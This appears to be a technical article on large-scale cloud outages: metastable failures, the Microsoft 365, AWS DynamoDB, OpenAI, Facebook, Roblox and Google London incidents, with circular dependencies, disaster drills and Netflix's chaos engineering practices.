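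Adding capacity raises the load a system can safely handle, but operators often can't add it fast enough. Huang and colleagues point out that losing a cache that answers 99% of requests can multiply the load on the database by 100, and few operators could add enough machines to handle that during an outage. In their cache experiment, lengthening the timeout from one second to two made the system less vulnerable, but it took longer to notice failed requests.

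Changes that engineers make after one outage can also worsen the loop in a later one. In June 2014, a power loss at AWS overloaded the locking service of SimpleDB, a database. Storage servers that could not reach the locking service tried several times and then took themselves out of service. The engineers decided that the servers had given up too early and should keep retrying. About a year later, servers in DynamoDB, a different AWS database, kept retrying in a similar way and overloaded the system they depended on. After an outage in April 2013, Spotify added extra logging to its error handling to find out why retries had surged. In June, a load spike set off more retries, and the logging increased the work each retry required.

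### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. Microsoft published a preliminary report on 16 November and then a full one, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

The fault was in a network gateway, a large group of servers that pass users' traffic on to Microsoft 365 services. In July, Microsoft had released a fix for these servers in stages over several weeks. Under certain loads, a defect in the fix made threads compete for a lock that only one thread can hold at a time, until the server stopped responding. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, as saying the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while the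 company's load tests had concentrated on weaker ones. The defect did no visible harm for more than three months, so the staged release could not reveal it.

On 11 November, an unrelated problem took nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service. At 01:07 UTC the next day, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved its traffic from a second, independent gateway to the one that Exchange Online used. Such moves are routine, and Microsoft says the missing capacity would have caused no trouble on its own. The servers began to fail about 15 hours later, when American traffic peaked. Microsoft dates the start of the disruption to 16:20 UTC.

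Microsoft's traffic software automatically redirects requests from failed servers to healthy ones. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) reports that this made the outage worse, because the extra requests caused the same fault on the servers that received them. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours. If only a fifth of the servers are working, each has to handle five times its usual share. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate problem had disabled them, and the failure spread around the world.

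By 19:20 UTC, Microsoft had concluded that the problem was the number of missing servers, not a traffic spike, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). When servers came back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them and they stopped responding again. The usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that was months old, so engineers wrote an update to undo it. Working in groups of servers, they took each one out of service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and returned it to the pool, and they restored traffic gradually.

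The faulty change was gone from part of the gateway by 07:20 UTC on 13 November, but the disruption for users lasted until 16:10. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 on 14 November. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. HeadTopics' *Microsoft365大規模障害の原因は設計上の欠陥と負荷集中による連鎖停止* (2026), a Japanese summary of Lamanna's account, explains that Teams could switch away from the failed gateway but Exchange Online could not.

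Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, and it had doubled the time that Exchange Online keeps trying to deliver a message from 24 to 48 hours. However, IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and other health services in Britain, some of which cancelled operations. It also cites an estimate by the Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, that losses were about $7 billion.

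The outage fits the definition of a metastable failure quite well. The extra Teams traffic, the missing capacity and the daily peak together triggered it, and two feedback loops sustained it. Redirected traffic made more servers fail, which produced more redirected traffic, and waiting traffic knocked out the servers that came back. The same software had carried ordinary traffic for months, so with the defect in place the gateway could be either healthy or stuck. The disruption also continued through the American night, after the peak that helped start it had passed.

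Two details make it less clear that the overload sustained itself. The published accounts do not show when the Teams traffic moved away again or when the missing 14% returned, so part of the trigger may have lasted as long as the outage. Engineers also removed the defect as they restarted the servers. If they had restarted them with the defect still in place and let traffic back slowly, and the gateway had then handled normal load, that would have shown that the loop, not the defect, was keeping it down. With so many customers offline, Microsoft had good reason not to try that.

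None of these press accounts calls the failure metastable. ITPro quotes Microsoft's description of it as a "cascading failure", which Huang and colleagues list among the older names for metastable failures. However, a cascade can be a chain of failures without a loop. Microsoft plans to change how it distributes traffic so that failures cannot cascade, divide the gateway's capacity into partitions with smaller failure zones, and change how Teams traffic responds to failures. These changes would weaken the loop and limit its spread, which should also help against defects that Microsoft has not yet found. They will work only if the gateway refuses some traffic when a partition is full, because otherwise the excess requests will again go to full servers.

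## Outages caused by automation

In Microsoft's November 2026 outage, traffic software spread the failure by moving requests away from broken servers, as it normally does. Operators know that automation carries this risk, but engineers could not make all the necessary changes by hand. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025), the DynamoDB database service uses hundreds of thousands of DNS records to run its load balancers in each region. Software updates the records when AWS adds capacity, when hardware fails and when traffic needs to be redistributed. An engineer who spent one minute checking each of 200,000 records would need about 139 days of non-stop work. A fault in this software caused the outage of 19 and 20 October 2025.

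### How DynamoDB lost its address

Two programs manage the DNS records. The DNS Planner watches the load balancers and regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers behind each name customers connect to and the share of traffic each should get. The DNS Enactor applies the plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. If the Planner fails, the existing records stay in place. Three Enactors do the same work independently in three availability zones, so losing a zone does not stop updates.

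Before changing a name, an Enactor has to take a lock, and if another Enactor holds it, it waits and tries again. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, explains what went wrong. The Enactors usually lose the contest for a lock about equally often, but that night one of them lost several times in a row and fell far behind. With invented plan numbers, the events ran like this:

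| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Plan in use for the region's main name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than the one in use and starts work | | 109 |
| 2 | Waits for locks | Applies plan 145 to every name | 145 |
| 3 | Gets the lock and applies plan 110 | Starts deleting very old plans | 110 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 110 | none |

The delayed Enactor compared plan ages only once, at the start, and the result was out of date by step 3. Wayne's two-thread counter has the same fault, a gap between checking something and acting on it.

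At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October, the region's main DynamoDB name lost all its addresses. The next plan should have restored them, but a rollback feature blocked the repair. Each update also saves a pointer to the plan it replaces, in the same transaction as the address change, so that an operator can quickly go back. The code could not handle a missing plan, so every later update failed in all three Enactors.

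Much of the system worked as designed. Route 53 carried out every change correctly, the lock prevented simultaneous writes, and the clean-up deleted a plan that really was very old. The team later modelled the system in TLA+ and found that the original design was correct but details of the code had drifted from it over the years. Howard said that a formal model made at the start would not necessarily have prevented the outage.

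The responsible team alone received hundreds of alarms, and the one that pointed directly at the cause got lost among them. Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 AM. Many of their recovery tools depended on a working Enactor, so they fixed some of those tools before restoring the records at 2:25 AM. Customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes as old DNS answers expired from caches.

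### The lease manager and the load balancers

EC2, AWS's virtual-server service, took almost 12 hours longer to recover. Its lease manager, the DropletWorkflow Manager, holds a lease on every physical server and renews it every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases lapsed throughout the DNS failure. As intended, virtual servers already running kept working, and EC2 did not start new ones on machines without a lease.

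When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew so many leases across the region that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, which left it in a metastable failure. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this, so its engineers proceeded carefully. At 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which cleared the queues. The manager had restored all the leases by 5:28 AM.

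The system that sends network settings to new virtual servers then fell behind, so new servers started without a working network. Delays grew from 6:21 AM and ended by 10:36 AM. Meanwhile, the health-check system for Network Load Balancer, an AWS service that distributes customers' traffic, brought new servers into use before their settings arrived. Checks on healthy equipment alternated between failing and passing, and each change removed load balancers from DNS or put them back.

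Extra work overloaded AWS's health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which moved traffic out of whole availability zones and took working capacity out of service. This left some customers without enough capacity to carry their load. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 AM, which ended the connection errors, and switched it on again at 2:09 PM.

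Automation prolonged the outage for some users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. When login credentials on its servers expired, software tried to replace the servers, but EC2 could not start new ones. This left the affected customers' systems half-changed, and AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October.

AWS promised to fix the race between the Enactors and add protections against wrong DNS plans before switching the DNS automation back on. It also promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover, to test the lease manager's recovery regularly, and to slow the intake of network changes when the queue is long. According to Howard, the DNS fix was live in every region by 28 October.

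### AWS in December 2021 and OpenAI in December 2024

On 7 December 2021, automation caused congestion in the same region. AWS runs customers' applications on its main network and hosts monitoring, internal DNS and parts of the EC2 control plane on a separate internal network (AWS, 2021). At 7:30 AM Pacific time, an automated process adding capacity to a service on the main network caused many programs on the internal network to open connections at once. The surge overwhelmed the devices that join the two networks. Messages slowed down, and programs responded by opening more connections and retrying.

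These programs had well-tested code that should have made them wait longer between attempts. A hidden fault in that code had been in production for many years before this scaling activity exposed it. The congestion also cut off live monitoring data and slowed the tools engineers use to release changes, so they worked from logs. They moved DNS traffic to other paths by 9:28 AM, then isolated the heaviest sources of traffic one by one. The network devices had fully recovered by 2:22 PM. Virtual servers that were already running were unaffected, but customers had trouble starting new ones for much of the day. AWS immediately disabled the scaling activity and said it had enough capacity to do without it for the time being.

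OpenAI's outage on 11 December 2024 began with a new telemetry service meant to improve reliability. The company runs hundreds of clusters with Kubernetes, open-source software that starts and manages programs on groups of machines. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) reports that the service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane. The work needed for each request grew with the size of the cluster, so the total load grew roughly with the square of the number of machines. A cluster 50 times larger than the test cluster would have had about 2,500 times the load. The test had shown no problem. Before the release, engineers had checked the service's processor and memory use, but not the load on the control plane.

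Running programs should survive a control-plane failure, but OpenAI's services relied on the control plane's DNS to find each other. Cached DNS answers kept them working for up to 20 minutes while the rollout continued. Alerts fired at 3:13 PM Pacific time, and engineers knew the cause by 3:16 PM, but the rollout did not finish until 3:20 PM. To remove the new service, the engineers needed the control plane that it had overloaded. They simultaneously shrank clusters, blocked some requests and added control-plane servers. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 PM and the last at 7:38 PM.

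Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) points out that a staged release also spreads a fault's effects over time. If engineers notice the fault only after the release, it may be harder to trace to the change.

### What the failures have in common

In these outages, programs acted on stale information. The delayed Enactor relied on an old comparison, and OpenAI's cached DNS answers made services look healthy after the control plane had failed. Shortening the delay makes such faults rarer, but engineers can eliminate them by making the check part of the change. The Enactors' transactions already did this for the lock, since an update failed if the lock's holder had changed. A similar condition on the plan's age would have rejected plan 110.

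Many machines also did the same thing at once. Every machine in OpenAI's clusters called the control plane, and in the 2021 AWS outage many programs opened connections simultaneously. Redundancy does not help against this. DynamoDB's three Enactors could survive the loss of a zone, but they ran the same code, so one missing plan stopped all three.

In some outages, protective software removed capacity that was still working. If a service spreads its load over three zones that are each 60% busy, losing one raises the other two to 90%, and losing two would leave the last one needing 180% of its capacity. Meta's *Hardware Remediation At Scale* (2018) reports that some temporary hardware faults are more common under heavy load, so software that takes faulty machines out of service may remove the most machines when the service has the least spare capacity.

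Finally, some repair software could not recover from states its designers had not foreseen. AWS had designed its customer-support site to bypass an account system if that system did not respond. In October 2025 the account system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. In 2021, API Gateway servers at AWS reached a state in which they had to be replaced, but the automatic replacement could not work until EC2 recovered.

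### Guards

Operators can limit how fast automation removes capacity and set a minimum that must remain. Suppose a service has 100 servers, each 60% busy, and a broken health-check system reports them all as dead. Without a limit, the software removes all 100. If it can remove only five every ten minutes, 85 are left after half an hour, each about 71% busy. AWS took 2 hours and 44 minutes to switch off the failover after detecting its load-balancer problem, and in that time software with this limit would have removed 80 servers. A minimum of 70 servers would have stopped it after an hour, with the remaining servers about 86% busy.

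Requiring software to keep a minimum number of servers in use causes requests to fail when the health checks correctly report too many broken servers. If the minimum is 70 out of 100 servers and 40 are broken, the software has to leave ten broken servers in use, and about one request in seven fails. Engineers therefore have to choose a minimum that the service can run on and set an alarm for when the software reaches it. Network software can apply the same idea by keeping a faulty link in use if disabling it would leave a group of servers with too few paths.

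*Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (2023) describes SWARM, a system that estimates how each possible repair would affect customers' connections and then ranks the repairs. This is more precise than the simple safety checks that existing automatic repair relies on. On failures from a large cloud provider, SWARM did over 700 times better than the leading alternative in some cases. Its estimates still depend on current information about the network.

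Destructive actions need a check that does not rely on the reasoning used to choose them. DynamoDB's clean-up chose which plans to delete by their age. If it had also looked up which plan the region's main name was using and refused to delete that one, customers would have got somewhat outdated addresses, most of which would probably have worked. The check and the deletion have to happen in one transaction, or the plan could come into use after the check but before the deletion. A simpler rule would reject any change that leaves a name with no addresses.

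Engineers can also reduce how often automation acts. Howard said most new DynamoDB plans came from added capacity and routine traffic shifts, which can take hours, and that the race would never have appeared with fewer plans. AWS could use a slow path for these changes and keep a fast one for emergencies, but engineers would then rarely use the fast path and could not be sure it works. AWS is also dividing DynamoDB into separate copies called cells, each with its own DNS management, so that one bad update cannot affect a whole region.

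The last safeguard is to stop the automation manually. At 5:38 AM on 20 October, AWS finished disabling the DNS automation in every region, because the same race condition could have occurred in any of them. The DNS records then stayed as they were, and AWS could not add capacity automatically, but DynamoDB's team plans capacity weeks or months ahead. A manual stop is useful only if the service can run for a while without the automation and engineers can reach the switch during a failure. OpenAI's engineers could not reach theirs, and the company promised to build an emergency route to its control planes.

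### How often automation prevents outages

*A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza et al., 2018) reports that between 1 April and 1 May 2018, Facebook's repair software fixed 99.7% of failures in rack switches, which connect the servers in a rack, and 99.5% in the fabric switches above them. It fixed 75% of failures in the core devices that connect datacentres, many of which ran suppliers' software that the repair system could not work with. A typical repair turned a network port off and on again. Once started, repairs took between 3 and 30 seconds on average.

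These percentages do not count prevented outages. Rack switches waited an average of one day for repair and fabric switches three days, so most of these failures were evidently not urgent, and technicians could have dealt with some of them in time. In at least 8.5% of the repairs, the software only collected details and passed the problem to a technician. Still, the software saved people much routine work, and manual work also causes outages. Meza and colleagues found that human errors caused network incidents at about twice the rate that hardware faults did. In February 2017, an AWS engineer following an established procedure mistyped a command and removed too many servers from S3, the storage service, according to ITPro's *The top three most likely reasons for a cloud outage*.

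Public incident reports cannot show whether automation prevents more outages than it causes, because they leave out failures that automation repaired. AWS commits to publishing a summary only after an event with broad and significant effects on customers, and it lists 18 since 2011. According to ITPro, most costly cloud outages are small ones, for which customers may never get a full explanation, so harm from automation can also go unreported. If software handled 10,000 faults a year and turned one into a major outage, while engineers working by hand would have let 100 become major outages, the public record would contain only the one outage that automation caused.

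Surfing Complexity's *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* proposes that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents involve either a manual attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour from a part meant to improve reliability. The October 2025 and OpenAI outages fit this well, but the same selection effect applies here. If protective software handles the simple failures, the ones that remain will tend to involve that software, even if it does far more good than harm. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* calls such software a net benefit, but gives no measurements.

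Rare automation failures may account for much of total downtime. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant, Roman Siewko, who put AWS's availability at 99.95% over the five years to 25 October 2025. That is about 22 hours of downtime, and the AWS outages of December 2021 and October 2025 together lasted about 21 hours. InfoQ does not explain how he counted partial failures, so the match may be a coincidence.

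Operators have the data needed for a better answer, including how often their software acts, how often it makes things worse, and what happens while it is switched off. Facebook's study did not report absolute numbers of failures, so outsiders cannot calculate how many repairs its percentages represent.

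## Hidden dependencies and disaster drills

OpenAI's engineers hit a circular dependency when they needed an overloaded control plane to remove the cause of its overload. In a circular dependency, a system can't recover without something that itself needs that system. These loops usually form by accident, as teams that know only their own component add one connection at a time. They tend to do no harm until a large part of the system stops.

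### Why dependencies go unseen

Engineers learn about most dependencies by watching a running system, but traces of ordinary requests omit the calls that a service makes only when it starts or when something else has failed. Google Cloud (2026) describes an example from a power failure in London in October. While engineers were repairing Apigee Edge, a product for managing companies' APIs, some virtual servers tried to reach an outside software repository as they started. The attempts timed out, and the servers started with an older version of the software, which delayed the repair.

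Other dependencies are easy to forget because almost every program has them. Most programs need DNS to find each other, a password or certificate to prove their identity, and a control plane to start new copies. Monitoring often runs on the same machines and network as the systems it watches, so it can fail along with them. Suppliers add dependencies too. Google Cloud's June 2025 outage also took down several Cloudflare services, and Cloudflare accepted responsibility for "our chosen dependencies" in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

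A small example shows how a loop can stay hidden. Suppose a company has a registry that tells programs where to find each other, a scheduler that starts programs on machines, and a store that hands out passwords. To start, each needs one of the others:

```
registry       -> scheduler        (needs a machine to run on)
scheduler      -> password store   (needs its password)
password store -> registry         (needs the address of its disks)
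```

When a registry, a scheduler and a password store depend on each other in a loop, the company can lose any two of them and still recover. If only the password store is left, it gives the scheduler its password, and the scheduler then starts the registry. Recovery fails only when all three are down at once. If each were down for one hour a year, at random and independently, that would happen for about one hour in 77 million years. Engineers could therefore restart each system many times and reasonably conclude that restarts work. But a power cut or a bad network change can stop all three together, and then none can start because each needs another to be running.

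### Facebook, 4 October 2021

On 4 October 2021 Facebook lost its backbone, the private network of fibre-optic cables that connects its datacentres. According to Facebook (2021), engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity, and it took down every connection. An audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. Facebook has not published the command or the bug, and a spokesman told Communications of the ACM that the company had nothing to add.

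Facebook's small sites near users also answer DNS queries for its names. They announce the addresses of their DNS servers through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share what they can reach. A site that cannot contact the datacentres withdraws its announcement, since it probably has a bad connection. The rule is sensible when one site is cut off, but on 4 October all of them were, so they all withdrew their announcements and DNS servers that were still running became unreachable. Outsiders noticed the DNS failure first, but Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* explains that it was only a symptom.

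The engineers needed the failed systems to make the repair. They normally reached the datacentres over the network, which was down. Their out-of-band access, a separate route for emergencies, was down too, and Facebook's account does not explain why. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook had to send people to the datacentres, which it had designed to resist intruders, so the buildings were hard to enter and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access.

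Facebook considers slower recovery from a rare failure an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security. That is a reasonable defence of the locks on the doors, but not of the emergency route's failure, which slowed the repair without improving security.

Power use at individual datacentres had fallen by tens of megawatts, so switching everything on at once when the backbone came back could have endangered electrical equipment and caches. Engineers raised the load gradually. They had practised this in "storm" drills, which take a service, a datacentre or a whole region offline, but they had never run a drill with the entire backbone offline.

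### Roblox, 28–31 October 2021

Later that month, Roblox, an online gaming platform with 50 million daily players, was down for 73 hours. With more than 18,000 servers, it was well below hyperscale, but its account of the outage is unusually detailed. The company ran all its back-end services on one cluster of Consul, a program that records where services are and whether they are healthy (Roblox, 2022). Its scheduler and password store also relied on Consul.

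The trouble began on the afternoon of 28 October, when the time Consul took to write a record rose from less than 0.3 seconds to about two. Engineers from Roblox and HashiCorp, which makes Consul, first suspected a slow machine and replaced it. When players began to drop off, the engineers suspected too much load and moved the cluster to machines with twice as many processor cores. Next they restored Consul's data from a copy made before the outage, and Consul worked until they let internal services reconnect. They then spent hours cutting the load, reducing services from hundreds of instances to fewer than ten and health checks from one a minute to one every ten minutes, but Consul had failed again by 02:00 on 30 October.

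The cause was a new feature called streaming, which distributed updates more efficiently. Roblox had turned it on for more services over several months. On 27 October, it turned streaming on for the service that routes traffic and gave that service 50% more machines. This worked for a day. But when there were many reads and writes at once, streaming made threads wait for each other, and the larger machines probably made that worse. Engineers switched streaming off on the afternoon of 30 October, and write times returned to normal.

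Some Consul machines remained slow whenever they led the cluster, so the engineers kept them from staying in the lead. HashiCorp found the cause days later. Consul's log library kept a list of free space in its file, and the list had grown to 7.8 megabytes. The library rewrote the whole list every time it added an entry of 16 kilobytes or less, so it wrote almost 500 times as much data as necessary.

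Roblox's monitoring relied on Consul, so the engineers lacked some of the data that would have helped them find the cause. The company says this "severely hampered" them, but it attributes the length of the outage mainly to the difficulty of diagnosing two largely unrelated faults deep inside Consul. Better monitoring might have saved many hours, though the number is unknown.

Roblox needed nearly 21 more hours to restart after Consul was stable. Its caches, which normally handle a billion requests a second, had to start from empty. The tool that installed them was built for small adjustments to a running system. The old copy of Consul's data had left the caches with wrong scheduling records, and the scheduler kept sending work to a broken machine because it looked empty. The caches were ready at 05:00 on 31 October. From 10:00 the company admitted randomly chosen players in steps of about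 10%, checking the databases and caches after each step, and all players had access again at 16:45.

Roblox has since made its monitoring independent of the systems it monitors, moved some critical services to separate Consul clusters, and begun building a second datacentre for its back end. It also redesigned its cache installation so that it can start from scratch.

### Breaking the loop

The simplest protection is a layered start-up order, in which each system may need only systems in lower layers to start. In the three-system example, engineers could give the registry a fixed list of machines so that it no longer needs the scheduler, then start the registry, the password store and the scheduler in that order. The data store beneath Meta's ServiceRouter is a bottom layer of this kind. Engineers should use the fixed list at every start, because a list kept only for emergencies will go out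 of date.

If teams record which systems depend on which, software can find circular dependencies. It removes every system that depends on nothing, then every system that depends only on those already removed, and repeats until it can remove no more. Any system left over is in a loop or depends on one. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes continuous tests at Facebook that check the written recovery procedures for circular dependencies and notify the engineers on duty if they find one.

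These tests cannot find a dependency that nobody wrote down. Engineers can find one by blocking calls, for example by running a start-up procedure on machines that can reach only the lower layers, so that a hidden call fails during the test. Facebook's storm drills do this for a whole datacentre, using network rules to cut it off from the others.

Engineers can also design services to be statically stable. A statically stable service keeps working from the last state it received when the control plane is down, and needs no changes to survive a failure. EC2 virtual servers that were already running when DynamoDB failed kept running this way, but Roblox's services needed Consul for up-to-date addresses. A saved list of addresses would probably have stayed mostly correct for a while, because the scheduler could not start programs in new places while Consul was down.

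Static stability requires spare capacity that is already running. Suppose a service needs 300 servers at its peak and runs in three zones. With 100 servers in each zone, losing a zone leaves 200, and the service must start another 100 while other services in the region are trying to do the same. With 150 in each zone, losing one still leaves the 300 it needs, but the operator pays for 50% more servers all year. The protection is also temporary, because passwords expire and saved addresses go out of date, as with OpenAI's cached DNS answers, which lasted at most 20 minutes.

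Engineers also need a way into their systems that does not use the normal network, DNS or login system. Cloudflare built such backup routes after its 2025 outages. Attackers might use these routes too, so each one needs strong protection of its own. Each also needs regular tests with the normal route switched off, or engineers may discover during an outage that both routes depend on the same cable or login server.

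### Google's DiRT exercises

Google's site reliability engineers founded Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), a programme of deliberate disasters, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, a 2012 article, describes it as an annual event that lasted several days and involved hundreds of engineers and operations staff across the company. The organizers broke live systems and kept key experts and managers from helping.

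DiRT began with teams writing safe tests of their own services, though some of the tests were not very useful. The first large exercise shut down the servers that held the company's source code and exposed several functions that had no second copy. In a later exercise, a simulated earthquake took out a datacentre near San Francisco and cut off the headquarters in Mountain View. Some teams had planned to move their services to their office workstations, which were now unreachable. The loss of the datacentre also broke the login systems in unexpected ways, and most teams could not use their workstations.

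The earthquake also revealed dependencies that no trace would show. Offices elsewhere had to take over emergency duty, but redirecting the alerts to them depended on a system that had failed. A system for approving internal business requests switched over correctly, but everyone who could approve requests or appoint other approvers was in Mountain View. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency conference call. More than 100 found it the next time, but the line could hold only 40. When a datacentre on backup generators needed diesel, nobody there knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

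These exercises take a lot of staff time. One that occupied 300 people for three days would use 900 working days, or about four years of one person's time. DiRT has also caused accidental outages, which sometimes led to lost revenue. To limit the damage, experts from several teams reviewed each test, every test had a plan for reversing it, and a central command centre monitored all of them. Google also excused services that it already knew would fail.

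The benefit is harder to measure, because nobody can count the outages that a drill prevented. But some of the problems it found, such as a conference line that was too small, cost little to fix and would have caused real trouble if they had first come up during an earthquake.

### Draining datacentres at Facebook

Software and configuration change too fast for an annual exercise to keep recovery procedures current. Facebook therefore built Maelstrom, which drains a datacentre by moving its traffic to the others. Operators write a runbook, which lists tasks and the order in which they must run. To drain a messaging service, for example, Maelstrom first sends new sessions elsewhere, waits until few old ones remain, and then closes those so that users reconnect to another datacentre. Maelstrom drains web traffic before the back-end services that handle it. It moves traffic in steps, at a speed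 that depends on the health of the remaining datacentres. The runbook for one datacentre's user traffic had 79 tasks and 109 dependencies.

Veeraraghavan and colleagues report that Facebook ran several drain tests a week, at different times of day, each on the datacentre that had gone longest without one. Users were not supposed to notice. Every quarter, Facebook ran more severe storm tests, which also stopped data replication and all calls between services.

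The first drain tests took more than ten hours and repeatedly stopped when engineers hit an unknown dependency or caused a failure. In one test, they returned web traffic to a datacentre after 55 minutes without restoring a back-end service it needed. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic and continued for more than five hours, until an operator restored the service. The engineers then added the dependency to the runbook. By 2018, Maelstrom could drain all user traffic from any datacentre in less than 40 minutes.

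Facebook had used the system in more than 100 real outages and incidents over four years. When cable cuts removed over 85% of one datacentre's network capacity, Maelstrom moved most user traffic away in about 17 minutes. In another case a configuration change crashed every copy of a search program in one datacentre. Draining traffic took seven minutes and finding the cause took 20, so users had a much shorter outage than if engineers had waited for a diagnosis before draining.

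Veeraraghavan and colleagues considered drain tests more reliable than logs and traces for identifying dependencies, but they did not publish how many each method found. They also gave up their early aim of removing people from disaster response, because human judgement was too hard to encode. Operators can skip tasks or override checks, and the team reviews each override afterwards.

### What drills leave untested

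Maelstrom depends on a disaster leaving some of Facebook's datacentres healthy enough to take the traffic, but the backbone failure of October 2021 affected all of the company's infrastructure. Years of storm drills helped engineers add load safely afterwards, but had not prepared them to reach routers when both the network and DNS were down.

No large operator can switch off its whole service to find out whether it would start again. Engineers can try a full restart on an isolated copy, though *Weathering the Unexpected* warns that such copies may be configured differently from the real system. Excusing a service from a drill because it is known to fail avoids a pointless outage, but then nobody sees how its failure affects the programs that depend on it. Real disasters also bring problems that drills don't anticipate. Krishnan, who led DiRT, told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy "corrected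 a lot of our assumptions".

Drill results also go out of date. Meta makes 100,000 configuration changes a day, or about nine million between quarterly storm tests. Very few of them will add a dependency that matters, but an engineer has no quick way to check whether last quarter's result still holds.

### The London power failure of October 2026

Google had been running disaster exercises for two decades when one of the three zones in its London region lost power on 20 October 2026. The datacentre had two main power feeds. Feed B was switched off for repairs after a routine generator test six days earlier had found problems. At 06:53 British time, an underground cable fault cut feed A. The backup generators should have started, but their controllers measured the voltage on feed B upstream of the open switch, where the line was still live, and so registered the site as powered. The site had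 two controllers for safety, but both ran the same logic and used the same sensors.

Staff tried to switch to another power source through the controllers, but the same reading caused the controllers to block the switch. The batteries ran out at about 07:00. The data halls had power again by 08:20, but the main disruption lasted until 13:08, partly because many storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed time to recover. According to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*, customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card for several hours, and the failure affected the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales.

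Services in a single zone were bound to fail, but so did several regional services, which Google designs to survive the loss of a zone. Google attributes this to a sudden rise in demand on the other two zones and to control planes that depended on the lost one. Apigee X, another product for managing programming interfaces, keeps three copies of its data across three zones and needs two copies to work. A scheduling mistake had put two copies in the zone that failed, and the service returned errors for more than seven hours. BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, relied on software that adds capacity automatically but could not do so during the failover. Google has since removed this dependency, which makes BigQuery more statically stable. Some automatic failovers of AlloyDB, a database, started up to 95 minutes late because the notice that triggers them was delayed.

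The database Bigtable switched to its copies in other zones as designed, and the data-processing service Dataflow mostly worked as expected. Google's report does not state which of the failed services had been through a drill that removed a whole zone, so it is unclear whether drills missed these faults or nobody had run them. Facility staff tested the generators every quarter, but they evidently had not caught what would happen if feed A failed while feed B was live but disconnected, a state that existed only because of the repair.

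Google has promised wider tests of how its services handle infrastructure failures, including the unplanned loss of power to a whole cluster. It is also checking the generator controllers at similar sites, and the London staff now practise the updated emergency power procedure twice every shift.

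## Chaos engineering experiments in production

Chaos engineering injects faults into a system that customers are using and checks whether the system copes. The faults, such as one service becoming slow, are smaller than those in a disaster drill, which takes away a whole datacentre or region. Much of the published work comes from Netflix, which rents thousands of servers from AWS. Netflix is smaller than a hyperscale operator, but it too has many services owned by separate teams.

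### Chaos Monkey

Netflix designed its service to survive the loss of any one server, but it did not rely on this design without testing it, because untested backups may fail (Netflix, 2011). It built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during the working day, when engineers are there to deal with any trouble. The company compared this to puncturing a tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon to practise changing it. According to ACM Queue, the program makes a random choice every hour, and a team can change the odds for its own service or opt out.

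A team that runs its service on a single server soon learns that it needs more. Haley Tucker, a Netflix engineer, said on the podcast *Break Things on Purpose* that Chaos Monkey still ran every day but found few problems. Gremlin, which sells fault-injection tools, produces the podcast.

Netflix also planned a Latency Monkey, which would slow down calls between services, and a Chaos Gorilla, which would simulate the loss of an availability zone. Hochstein (2018), in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, recalls that only Chaos Monkey was in use when he arrived, because Latency Monkey was "too dangerous". A slow service can hold up every program that calls it, so engineers needed a way to slow a service for only a few users.

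### The parts of an experiment

Netflix engineers turned the practice into a method. An early account, InfoQ's *Chaos Engineering*, lists four principles: define the hypothesis in terms of what the system delivers, use realistic faults, experiment in production, and automate the experiments to run continuously. The current *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last revised in March 2019, adds a fifth, which is to minimise the blast radius, or how many users an experiment can harm.

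Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP), which between one and four engineers built in about three years. Their example is the bookmarks service, which remembers where each viewer stopped watching:

| Part of the experiment | Bookmarks example |
|---|---|
| Steady state | Number of videos that users successfully start per second |
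| Hypothesis | Users can still start videos when the bookmarks service fails |
| Fault | Calls to the bookmarks service return an error |
| Groups | A random 1% of users get the fault, and another 1% serve as a control group |
| Stopping rule | End the experiment early if it harms users too much |
| Limit | All experiments running at once may affect at most 5% of traffic in a region |

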